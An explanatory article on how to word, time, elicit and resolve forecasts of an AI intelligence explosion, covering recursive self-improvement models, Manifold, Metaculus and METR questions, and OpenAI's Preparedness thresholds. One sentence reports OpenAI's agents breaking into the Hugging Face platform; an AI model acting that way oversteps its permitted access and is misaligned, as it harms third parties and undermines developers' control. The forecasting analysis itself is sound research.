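# Forecasting an intelligence explosion by a fixed date: how to word the question, choose the horizon, and elicit and combine the answers

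## What is an intelligence explosion, and what does a forecast of one have to state?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. The idea is about sixty years old, but for most of that time academics largely ignored it, and people discussed it on internet forums, in popular books and at small workshops. By 2026 the leading AI companies were openly trying to automate their own research, and forecasters were estimating probabilities and dates for what might follow.

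The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He did not spell out that the step repeats, with each machine designing the next, but the argument needs it, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

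"Unquestionably" is too strong. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as three premises: there will be AI as intelligent as people, someone will soon extend it beyond the human level, and AI beyond the human level will soon produce AI far beyond it. He identified the last premise as the weak point, because it holds only if a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis. It could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because each gain leads to a smaller one, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by economists, reaches a similar conclusion from growth theory: even if machines do all the research, an explosion need not follow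 if ideas become harder to find or some scarce input holds up the work.

### The loop, step by step

The modern version starts with AI systems doing some of the work of AI research and development (R&D), such as writing code, running experiments and checking results. It does not require a single ultraintelligent machine. There are small precedents for AI contributing to AI R&D. Ord lists the use of AI to find better training algorithms for neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way of multiplying matrices in 2022.

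The research then yields a better AI system, which can either do things the old one could not or do the same things with less computing power.

The research workforce grows whether a new AI system is more efficient or more capable. If the system needs half the computing power to run, a company can run twice as many copies on the chips it already has. If it is more capable, each copy does more kinds of work and does it faster or better. The larger workforce then builds the next system, which makes the process a loop.

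The possible size of that workforce explains much of the interest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, gives a rough estimate of 20 million researchers' worth of daily work, which could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI has enough chips to generate each day by the roughly 500,000 that models used to attempt AI research tasks that take a person a working day. Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes AI systems that match top researchers and need no more computing power to run than today's, and no such system exists yet. It also doesn't show how much 20 million researchers would achieve, since many would duplicate one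 another's work or wait for chips to run their experiments.

Chip design has long had this kind of feedback, since better chips run better design software, which helps engineers design better chips. Chan and colleagues argue that the AI loop may differ in the share of the work it includes. People still do most of the work of making a chip, so faster design software speeds up only part of the process. As AI systems replace people on more research tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger part of the process that produced it.

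### When the loop runs and nothing explodes

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more. Definitions of the term vary. Cunningham and colleagues found some so broad that they would cover almost any technology in human history, and a recent, narrow one from Anthropic that requires full automation. Ord's broad usage is more useful here. It includes cases where people still do nearly all the work, where the loop only multiplies the speed of progress, and where the gains soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is one possible result of the loop, in which progress speeds up dramatically.

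Chalmers gives an example of diminishing returns in which the loop runs without that result. Suppose a system is 10% more capable than its predecessor, the next gains only 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. If the starting level is 100, the generations reach 110, 115.5 and 118.4, and never pass 122. Every generation builds a better successor, so this is recursive self-improvement, but the total gain in capability is only about a fifth.

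If every generation gains 10% and takes a year to build, capability doubles every seven years or so, slightly more to be exact. This growth is exponential, but its percentage rate stays constant. For that rate to rise, the gains must grow or the generations must shorten. Chalmers describes the extreme case, in which faster machines halve the time each generation needs. If the first takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to go that far. Such models describe the early part of the curve, before some limit takes hold.

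*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a modelling paper, puts the transition to an intelligence explosion at a stability boundary, where the gains from self-improvement outrun the growing difficulty of research, rather than at a particular level of intelligence. Growth models locate that boundary using one number, the returns to research effort, which also bears on how long an explosion would take.

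How long one trip round the loop takes depends on what AI is improving. Chan and colleagues count better algorithms, data, code and research processes as software advances. Hardware advances are more or better chips. AI can help with both, but a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to manufacture and install in data centres. Better AI also earns revenue that buys more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this route to be slower than software too. Most of the recent literature therefore concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from software alone while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. Software improvements can also take time. The main training run of a leading model can last three months or more, though companies can keep improving the model after that run ends. Ord calls the time for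 one trip round the loop the generation time, and he shows that no process can grow to infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

### The parts of a forecast

A weather forecast might give a 70% chance that more than one millimetre of rain falls at a named station before midnight on Friday. The event is more than one millimetre of rain at that station, the deadline is midnight on Friday, and the probability is 70%. Resolution means deciding whether the event happened, in this case by checking the station's published record.

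A single forecast, such as a 70% chance of rain on Friday, is hard to call right or wrong, since Friday could be dry even if 70% was a good estimate. Over many forecasts, we can check whether the forecasters are calibrated. They are if the events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for 10% or 95%. But calibrated forecasts aren't always useful. Someone who knows that it rains on a third of days and says "33%" every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

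The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. In its common form it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. The 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If you believe the chance is q and report p, you expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p equals q, so you get the best expected score by reporting what you believe.

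A question about whether an intelligence explosion will happen by a given date resolves only once. A forecaster who gives it 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, but a single score is little evidence of skill. The forecaster has to be judged on other questions that have already resolved.

Good made a forecast of his own that has most of these parts. In a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces, he called it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. His forecast has an event, a deadline at the end of 2000, and a probability above 50%. He named no judge, but none was needed because the event clearly did not happen. The forecast's Brier score is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received.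 The miss counts against his date but not against his argument about what would follow once the machine existed.

### "Will there be an intelligence explosion soon?"

Nobody can score an answer to this question, because it leaves four things open.

Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ in which events they count. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, and gave them a definition when the term first came up. A large AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers used another, which Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reports in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* To see how far apart the two definitions are, suppose that AI systems speed up AI progress to ten times its present pace while human researchers still choose the projects,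 and that after six months a shortage of some kind brings the pace back down. Those six months would produce as many advances as five years at the present pace.

| Definition in | What has to happen | Does the example count? |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | AI drives a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, compressing years of advances into months or less | Yes |
| Field and colleagues | Each AI generation builds the next faster and better, and past some point the process needs no human intervention | No, people are still steering |
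| Cunningham and colleagues | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | No, and no physical process could |
| AI Impacts survey, as reported by Hastings-Woodhouse | Technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years because AI automates most R&D | Only if technology outside AI speeds up as much |

Cunningham and colleagues' definition works well in the mathematical model they chose it for, but a forecaster who adopted it would have to answer 0%. For practical purposes they use a milder idea, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues treat this as necessary for a software-driven explosion in their sense. It is not sufficient, because progress could accelerate on its own but too slowly to compress years of progress into months. Chan and colleagues' definition,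 compressed progress, fits the forecasts best, though "dramatic" and "years into months" still need numbers.

A forecast has to state who or what will determine whether an explosion has happened, because relying on a company, a panel of experts or a public index of AI capabilities could lead to different answers for the same year. The evidence would first appear inside a few companies, which use their newest systems internally before they release them. Chan and colleagues expect that much of the relevant data would exist only there, and they acknowledge in a note that nobody has yet settled how to define the event precisely enough to detect it.

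A forecast has to state what it assumes about the world. Chalmers qualified each of his premises with "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. Cunningham and colleagues note that political and regulatory limits could slow things substantially even if the technical conditions were in place. A forecast that sets such obstacles aside, or takes full automation of AI research as given, is conditional, and its probability can be very different from that of a forecast about the world as it is. For example, a forecaster might give 30% to full automation by some date and, if it happens, 40% to an explosion before that same date. If there is no other route to an explosion, the unconditional probability is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. Two people who agree completely can seem to disagree if one reports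 the conditional 40% and the other the unconditional 12%.

A forecast also has to state its time frame. Chalmers used the phrases "before long" and "soon after", and explained that he meant within centuries and within decades, respectively. He noted that many advocates of the idea would have said decades instead of centuries. A date such as the end of 2030 is a calendar deadline, while "within two years of full automation" is an elapsed window that starts only when full automation happens. Someone who thinks automation is far off but expects things to move quickly afterwards can consistently give a low probability for the calendar deadline and a high one for the elapsed window.

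As of autumn 2026 the loop exists in a partial form. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that some research staff hand over all their coding. This is evidence that AI takes part in research, but participation alone does not demonstrate a sustained process of improvement, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes. Chan and colleagues say that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. They base this on work by Cunningham and colleagues, who used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score over many AI benchmarks. By their calculation, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if one extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding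 agents came into use, and say it has been rising. The two papers therefore provide only one estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues call a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

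## How can the idea be turned into an event that can be checked?

Forecasters can turn "an intelligence explosion" into a checkable event by describing the structure of the process (such as AI systems that build better AI systems without people), its speed, the level of capability that AI reaches, or its effect on technology and the economy. Forecasting questions of all four kinds exist, and in some futures the answer to one would be yes and the answer to another no.

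### A loop that runs without people

Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a structural definition, since it depends on AI systems carrying on without people. They also called the resulting growth exponential, which doesn't quite fit, because growth is faster than exponential when each generation brings the same percentage gain in less time than the last.

It is also hard to check that people are no longer involved. An engineer who restarts a crashed training run has intervened. At the other extreme, compilers (programs that translate and optimise code) have long improved the software that AI runs on, and an interviewee cited them as a reason self-improvement is hard to define.

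*When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, is an attempt to define the event precisely. In each cycle, a single AI system has to choose a change to its own training, design or way of running, make the change, and score at least 5% higher on a standard benchmark. It has to do this three times in a row with no human intervention between cycles, and it can't pick from a menu of changes that people designed. Someone independent has to verify the result. In March 2026 traders gave this a 44% chance of happening before October 2028 and 89% before December 2035.

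These rules leave unclear whether a rise from 50% to 52.5% on a benchmark is enough or whether the score must reach 55%. A bigger problem is that a process with diminishing returns, like the one in Chalmers's example, can pass the test and then fade. If the gains start at 20% and halve each time, the first three satisfy the rules, but a system that starts at 100 never gets past 146. The rules also set no time limit, so three cycles of two years each would count. Yet they would exclude a company whose AI systems did all the research at ten times the present pace if a person had to approve each new model halfway through.

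Small changes to a structural definition produce different events. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to "autonomously build its own successor" will exist by the end of 2028. Clark's event needs one generation instead of three, and the system only has to be able to build its successor, so his 60% is compatible with the traders' 44%.

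### From one level to another

A definition by level names two points on a scale of capability and measures the time between them. In question 9062 on the forecasting site Metaculus, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens asks how long after the first weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will arrive. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can handle a broad range of tasks, and "weak" marks a modest version of it. In November 2024 the 283 forecasters had a median of 42.2 months. The middle half of their combined distribution ran from about one year to almost twelve years, with a 2.1% probability of less than a day and a 10.7% probability of more than fifty years.

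The 42.2 months is a length of time, so it doesn't give a date. At the time, the Metaculus forecast for the first weakly general system had a median of 2 October 2027. Adding 42.2 months gives April 2031, but only roughly, because the median of a sum is usually not the sum of the medians. The two waits may also be related, because whatever brings weak AGI early might also shorten the next step.

A short gap between the two levels would be a sign of an explosion, but the question leaves out the cause. If human researchers with far more chips took AI from weak AGI to superintelligence in two years, the answer would be the same as if AI had done the research. The question would also miss a case where AI systems compressed ten years of progress into one but stopped short of superintelligence. The choice of levels matters too. A similar Metaculus question about the first superintelligent "oracle",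 an AI that answers questions, had a median of 19.7 months, less than half the median for this one. The two questions may have attracted different forecasters, but the choice of end point probably explains some of the difference.

### Six years of progress in two

To define an explosion by its speed, forecasters need a unit of progress, and the usual measures give different results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several curves to four measures of AI capability and tests how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A forecaster who had chosen the fourth would have weaker grounds for saying that progress had accelerated.

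The fullest attempt at a speed question is a pilot survey from August 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). They recruited eight experts who had experience in machine-learning research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts who usually aren't AI specialists. One of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that the group doesn't represent AI experts as a whole.

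Their unit was effective compute, which combines the growth of computing power with the improvement of algorithms. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors converted algorithmic progress into the equivalent amount of extra training compute, and that later models of AI takeoff kept the method. METR's version compares an earlier, weaker model with a later, stronger one. The growth in effective compute is the factor by which a team would have to increase its computing power to match the later model if it had only the algorithms from the time of the earlier model, plus about three months to adapt them to a larger computer. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

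The hard part is deciding when two models perform equally well. Many earlier researchers used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. METR rejected it because it misses the gains from post-training, when developers teach a model to reason after it has learned to predict text. Instead, METR imagined a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other tests to judge the models' relative economic value.

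OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from late November 2026, has since revived perplexity, proposing it alongside other evaluations as the basis for capability thresholds that all AI developers would share. According to a Greek news article, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Missing those gains is a serious weakness for a forecast of an explosion, because both groups in the METR pilot thought that post-training was the part of AI development most likely to accelerate rapidly.

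The formal question in the pilot was how likely it is that "before 2029, there is a two-year period" in which the relative increase in effective compute "is equal to or greater than" the increase over the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024.

METR calls this a threefold acceleration, which means that the yearly growth factor is cubed. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year in the baseline period, it grows by g⁶ over six years. To grow by the same amount in two years, it has to grow by a factor h each year such that h² = g⁶, so h = g³. If g were 10, for illustration, effective compute would have to grow 1,000-fold a year, or tenfold every four months. Someone who took "threefold" to mean that the yearly factor triples would expect 30-fold growth a year, or 900-fold over two years, instead of the million-fold growth the question requires.

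How much algorithms would have to speed up also depends on the split between chips and algorithms. Suppose that the factor of 10 consisted of 4 from computing power and 2.5 from algorithms. If computing power kept growing fourfold a year, algorithms would have to improve 250-fold a year, about six times the old pace (ln 250 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 6). In a software-driven intelligence explosion, with chips constant, algorithms would have to supply the whole factor of 1,000, about seven and a half times the old pace. Both groups of forecasters thought that a significant acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, so a yes would probably require algorithmic progress to speed up far more than threefold. However, the formal wording doesn't require AI to be the cause, so an enormous burst of spending on chips would also count.

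Read literally, a two-year period that is over before 2029 has to begin by the end of 2026. The acceleration can start later, but then it has to be steeper. If effective compute grew tenfold in 2027, it would have to grow 100,000-fold in 2028, which is five years of baseline progress in one. METR's introduction also describes the event as an acceleration that follows AI matching top human researchers by 2027. If that happened in the middle of 2027, the last possible two-year period would have begun six months earlier. A forecaster who thought the period only had to begin before 2029 would have allowed two more years for the event.

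The introduction also describes the threefold acceleration as the progress of the past three years, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, happening every year. Epoch AI's findings suggest that AI may have progressed faster in those years than on average between 2018 and 2024. If so, the introduction's version would require faster progress than the formal question does.

The median probability on the formal question was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. METR then asked for the probability if evaluations showed AI systems outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects.

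| Group | Unconditional median | Median if AI beats people at month-long research projects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 experts | 20% | 20.5% |
| 10 superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

The gap between the groups shrinks from 12 points to 2.5, and METR concludes that this observation would settle most of their disagreement about acceleration. Nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters. A consistent forecaster who barely changes their answer on learning that a condition has come true either already expected it or thought it had little to do with the event. The experts' medians aren't enough to determine which explanation applies to them, because a group's median needn't change as one consistent person's answer would. The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth highest, so one person changing their answer can shift it.

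Success on RE-Bench, a set of shorter, day-long research engineering tasks, changed neither group's forecasts much. Many forecasters already expected AI to max it out by 2027. A consensus among experts that AI could replace human researchers had a larger effect. The experts thought it would make a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

METR and FRI worked hard on the wording, but participants' written explanations still suggested that they understood the terms differently. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while superforecasters were split on whether it did, so the two groups may have been forecasting somewhat different events. METR also reports that on several questions the answers differed by orders of magnitude, which makes some of the medians fragile.

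The event changed again as others repeated it. Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute triples by 2029. This presents two medians as a range and drops the requirement that the faster growth add up over two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the six years as years of "advancement", without mentioning effective compute, and attributes the conditional 18% to forecasters in general, although only the superforecasters gave it.

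### Effects outside the laboratory

The event can be an effect of an intelligence explosion, which is often what people care about most. The AI Impacts survey's definition is of this kind, with technological progress becoming more than ten times faster. The METR pilot included four extreme societal events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median expert gave each event a probability above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each one less than 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained.

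These events are easy to check because statisticians already measure energy use, but an intelligence explosion could happen without them. In a software-driven explosion, AI could make many years' worth of progress without using much more electricity. Chan and colleagues also point out that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. The events can also happen for unrelated reasons; for example, a large enough war could halve global energy use.

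The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asks about an economic event, the first time at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees report valuations of $10 billion or more each. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032, the median superforecaster by the end of 2033 and the median member of the public by the end of 2031. All three groups gave a median of 5% for the end of 2027. Such small companies reaching that value would suggest that AI was doing the work of large staffs. But the event could also happen if AI were good at running businesses and poor at research, and a stock-market bubble would make it more likely.

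### One future, opposite answers

Suppose weak AGI arrives in January 2027 and is already fairly close to superintelligence. A company soon hands all its research to AI systems that run on a fixed stock of chips, and nobody intervenes. Over the next two years the systems build three successors, each 6% better than the last on an agreed benchmark, and the third passes a test for superintelligence in January 2029. The systems spend much of their time waiting for chips to run experiments, so effective compute grows no faster than it did between 2018 and 2024. The government keeps the new system inside the company, and energy use and company valuations follow their earlier trends.

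The Manifold question resolves yes. The Metaculus question resolves at 24 months, well below the median forecast of 42.2. The METR question and the questions about energy and tiny companies resolve no. If one engineer had to approve every training run, the Manifold question would also resolve no, even if the engineer approved them all and nothing else changed.

The story is contrived but internally consistent. Two forecasters who both expected this future could report probabilities near 100% and near 0% for "an intelligence explosion" if one had the Manifold question in mind and the other the METR question.

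### The thresholds that companies use

AI companies have written their own definitions in policies that commit them to act when a model becomes capable enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the one called High if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer ...", compared with "those researchers' 2024 baseline". OpenAI then has to tighten its security controls.

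A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI accepts either of two indicators. The leading one is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging one is a model that brings about "a generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and keeps up that pace "sustainably for several months". If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

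This wording may change. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But the April 2025 version still seemed to be in use in late October, when OpenAI classified a new model under its cybersecurity thresholds (Help Net Security, 2026, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*).

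High is a poor stand-in for an intelligence explosion, because a good assistant for every researcher could raise the pace of research once without starting a loop. It is also hard to measure. Nobody can observe what the same researchers would have done with a human assistant, so companies often have to rely on staff estimates. Anthropic's researchers put the productivity gain from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, at roughly fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high.

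OpenAI's Critical threshold combines three of the four kinds of definition. Full automation of AI research is structural, a superhuman research scientist is a level of capability, and a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time is a speed. These can happen separately, although OpenAI treats them as one event. A superhuman research agent would meet the leading indicator even if it lacked the chips to run its experiments and so didn't speed up progress. A company might also meet the lagging indicator without full automation, by keeping people in charge of its research. Since either indicator is enough, reaching Critical is at least as probable as meeting the likelier indicator.

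Manifold already lists forecasting questions on when an OpenAI model will reach each of these thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI said that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the lagging indicator in the Critical wording comes too late, after about three years of effective progress. A fivefold pace produces that much in seven months (5 × 7 = 35 months), but if "several months" means three, the figure is only 15 months. The post also contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's threshold, which it gives as a twofold acceleration. With the same illustrative baseline of tenfold growth a year, effective compute would grow 100-fold a year under a twofold acceleration, 1,000-fold under the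 METR pilot's threefold and 100,000-fold under OpenAI's fivefold. The comparison is loose because OpenAI counts model generations and uses 2024 as its baseline.

The indicator's lag is a bigger problem for a safety policy than for a forecast, because a policy has to trigger in time for people to act. A forecaster can wait for the evidence and might even prefer the lagging indicator, since a speed-up that lasts for months is harder to mistake for one quarter of unusually fast progress. The METR wording is stricter still on this point, because it counts only growth that adds up to six years' worth.

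The post's other criticism applies to both. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, but doesn't define the term, explain how to compare one release with another, or give a number for "several months". A company that releases small updates every few weeks could reasonably claim many generations a year or none. The post proposes a sharper trigger, which is to halt when METR's task length reaches two months, meaning that an AI system can complete, half the time, a task that would take a skilled person two months.

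### Precise questions drift from the worry behind them

Field and colleagues call the difficulty with replacements like this one the specification problem. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit told them that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk that prompted it.

The two-month threshold is much clearer than "a generational model improvement", but it measures how well AI systems complete tasks that someone has already set. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to find the ideas harder. A system could therefore meet the threshold on tasks that people had chosen and still be unable to choose a good one. A participant in the METR pilot objected to RE-Bench on similar grounds, because they thought it captured little of the novelty and open-ended planning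 that research needs. Another expected developers to train their models to the test, even unintentionally. A benchmark may become a worse measure of the underlying ability once it triggers a policy or decides a bet.

Vaguer wording can cover more kinds of progress but is harder to check. METR's hypothetical panel of experts, asked to compare the economic value of two models, could account for progress that no current benchmark measures. But the panel would be costly to convene, and two panels might disagree widely.

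One option is to ask several precise questions and link them, so that no single proxy has to represent the whole idea. The METR pilot partly did this. Its forecasters estimated the chance of acceleration overall and in components such as physical compute and post-training. They also estimated the chance of acceleration if AI reached certain research abilities, and the chance of extreme events if acceleration occurred.

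Linking the questions was an improvement, because the unconditional medians alone, 20% and 8%, would show only that the experts were more inclined to expect acceleration. The linked answers suggest that the groups would nearly agree about acceleration if AI could do month-long research projects, but would still disagree enormously about what acceleration would do to the world. The question about physical compute also helps to separate acceleration that AI caused from acceleration that companies bought with more chips. Similarly, to help detect an explosion, Chan and colleagues want companies to report both the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of improvements in algorithms, so that outsiders could see whether the two rise together.

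But linking questions can also carry an ambiguity from one to the next. The forecasters who took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI kept that reading in every later question that assumed such an acceleration, so when they gave a high probability of extreme events, they were partly answering a question about AGI.

Linked questions also need a rule for combining the answers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of three indicators: a closed loop, a threefold acceleration and a large economic effect. Depending on how the indicators are related, the chance that all three happen could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and the chance that at least one happens anywhere from 20% to 60%. Requiring all three would exclude an explosion that stayed inside one company, while requiring only one would count a stock-market bubble as an explosion.

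Linked questions reduce the trade-off without removing it. In the imagined future above, the answers "yes, the loop closed" and "no, progress did not speed up" together suggest a shortage of chips, which neither would suggest alone. Whether that future counted as an intelligence explosion would still depend on the rule. Forecasters have to agree on it before the answers arrive, or each could pick the reading that made their own forecast look right.

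## Who decides whether it has happened?

Once forecasters have agreed on a rule, the decision on whether it has been met can rest on a public measurement, the company that built the AI, the person who wrote the question, an appointed panel, or a later vote of the forecasters. This choice also affects the forecast, because someone who expects an explosion but doubts that the judge will ever see evidence of it should give a low probability that the question resolves yes.

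### A published number

A published number requires the least trust, because anyone can look it up. The Manifold question about three self-improvement cycles relies partly on one, since each cycle must raise the system's score on a standard benchmark by at least 5%. But most benchmark scores stop at 100%. If the 5% is a proportional gain, a system has to start below about 86% to have room for three cycles (86.4 × 1.05³ ≈ 100). A system that starts at 90% could keep improving itself for years and never qualify on that benchmark, because the benchmark would become saturated, meaning that its scores would no longer reflect further improvement.

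A measure without a ceiling avoids saturation. One condition in Manifold's *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* is that AI software become at least 100 times more efficient within five years. But no statistical office publishes that figure, so someone has to estimate it, and two careful people could get different answers.

### The company's own report

Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these self-improvement risk levels* (2025) leaves the decision to the developer. Forecasters estimate when OpenAI will first report that a system has reached High or Critical, the two self-improvement thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. In autumn 2025, 45 forecasters expected High in December 2028 and Critical in September 2031. Slightly earlier, when there were 42 forecasters, the dates were April 2029 and October 2032. The date for Critical moved by about a year in the short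 time it took to add three forecasters. The parallel question about Anthropic, Metaculus' *Dates that Anthropic reports an AI reached these AI R&D risk levels* (2025), had only two forecasters in July 2025.

The event being forecast is the report, which may come long after the capability or not at all. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that OpenAI will have a Critical system by the end of 2031, and a 75% chance that, if it does, it will say so by then. If you rule out a mistaken report, your forecast should be 30%.

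OpenAI's interests can push its reports in either direction. Reporting Critical would oblige the company to halt development until it had specified safeguards, which gives it a reason to set the bar high. Other milestones are good publicity. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had, by its own metrics, met the goal it set the previous autumn of building an "automated research intern". The company had also chosen the definition. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, point out that this is an operational indicator and doesn't measure how much research the agents contribute. OpenAI itself noted that its growing supply of computing power makes such figures harder to interpret.

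A company can also change the scale. According to the background notes in Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, the previous version of OpenAI's framework had a somewhat similar category called Model Autonomy, with different definitions, and o3-mini had reached Medium in it. OpenAI began another rewrite in August 2026, and the Metaculus question stays open until January 2041. If the thresholds change before then, someone will have to translate the old ones into the new. The Manifold question isn't an independent check, because its creator relies on the Metaculus criteria, which rely on OpenAI.

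Outsiders have little evidence to check a report against, because much of it stays inside the company. Chan and colleagues note that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report. They suggest that governments could require independent auditors to evaluate systems before internal deployment, or place auditors inside some companies, and compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's oversight of its industry. Their proposal is meant to improve safety, but such auditors would also be better judges of whether a forecast had come true, because they could see the evidence and would have no product to sell.

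### One person's reading of the evidence

On Manifold, the person who creates a market usually decides its outcome. Manifold's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* resolves yes if there is "strong evidence" that an explosion has happened or is under way before 1 January 2035. Its creator defines an explosion as AI reaching AGI and then rapidly improving itself until it is far beyond human level in most cognitive domains, with profound effects on society. The definition excludes a brief leap followed by a plateau.

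The question's creator lists examples of evidence that might confirm an intelligence explosion, including a broad expert consensus that near-superintelligence is coming and clear reports of self-improvement. The self-improvement may involve language models that keep training on data they generate themselves, with limited human help. Developers already train models on synthetic data, so a lenient judge might accept reports of self-improvement years before a strict judge accepted that experts had reached a consensus.

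The market price was 78% in October 2025, but only about 15 people had traded, with a total volume of 685 mana, the site's play money. In January it had been 59%, with about 12 traders and 560 mana, according to an earlier copy on Manifold. The price rose 19 points on about 125 mana of trading, which one or two enthusiasts can supply, so the 78% is weak evidence of what informed people believe.

Some creators set themselves a clearer standard. In Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*, the creator promises to pick a threshold once they are at least 90% confident that it was the first one met. The question uses OpenAI's definitions as of 19 December 2023, so later changes to them don't affect it, and it counts unreleased systems. But nobody else can check the creator's confidence, and the creator may never learn what an unreleased system can do.

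### A council, and what happens when it splits

Some forecasters have proposed a "resolution council" for questions that no statistic can settle. This standing group would make a subjective judgment when the question came due. One draft question is about the council's best estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run by the start of 2030. A council could weigh evidence that no single benchmark captures, and it would be less exposed to one member's bias or loss of interest. It would still need access to company records, and somebody would have to keep it running while the question stayed open.

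Panel members may also disagree. A proposal in Metaculus' *Self-resolving question methods* uses a panel only as a fallback. Forecasters first predict without seeing one another's answers, then with the combined forecast visible. If that forecast settles at 2% or below, or at 98% or above, it becomes the answer. Otherwise three people decide, and if they aren't unanimous, the question is resolved as ambiguous.

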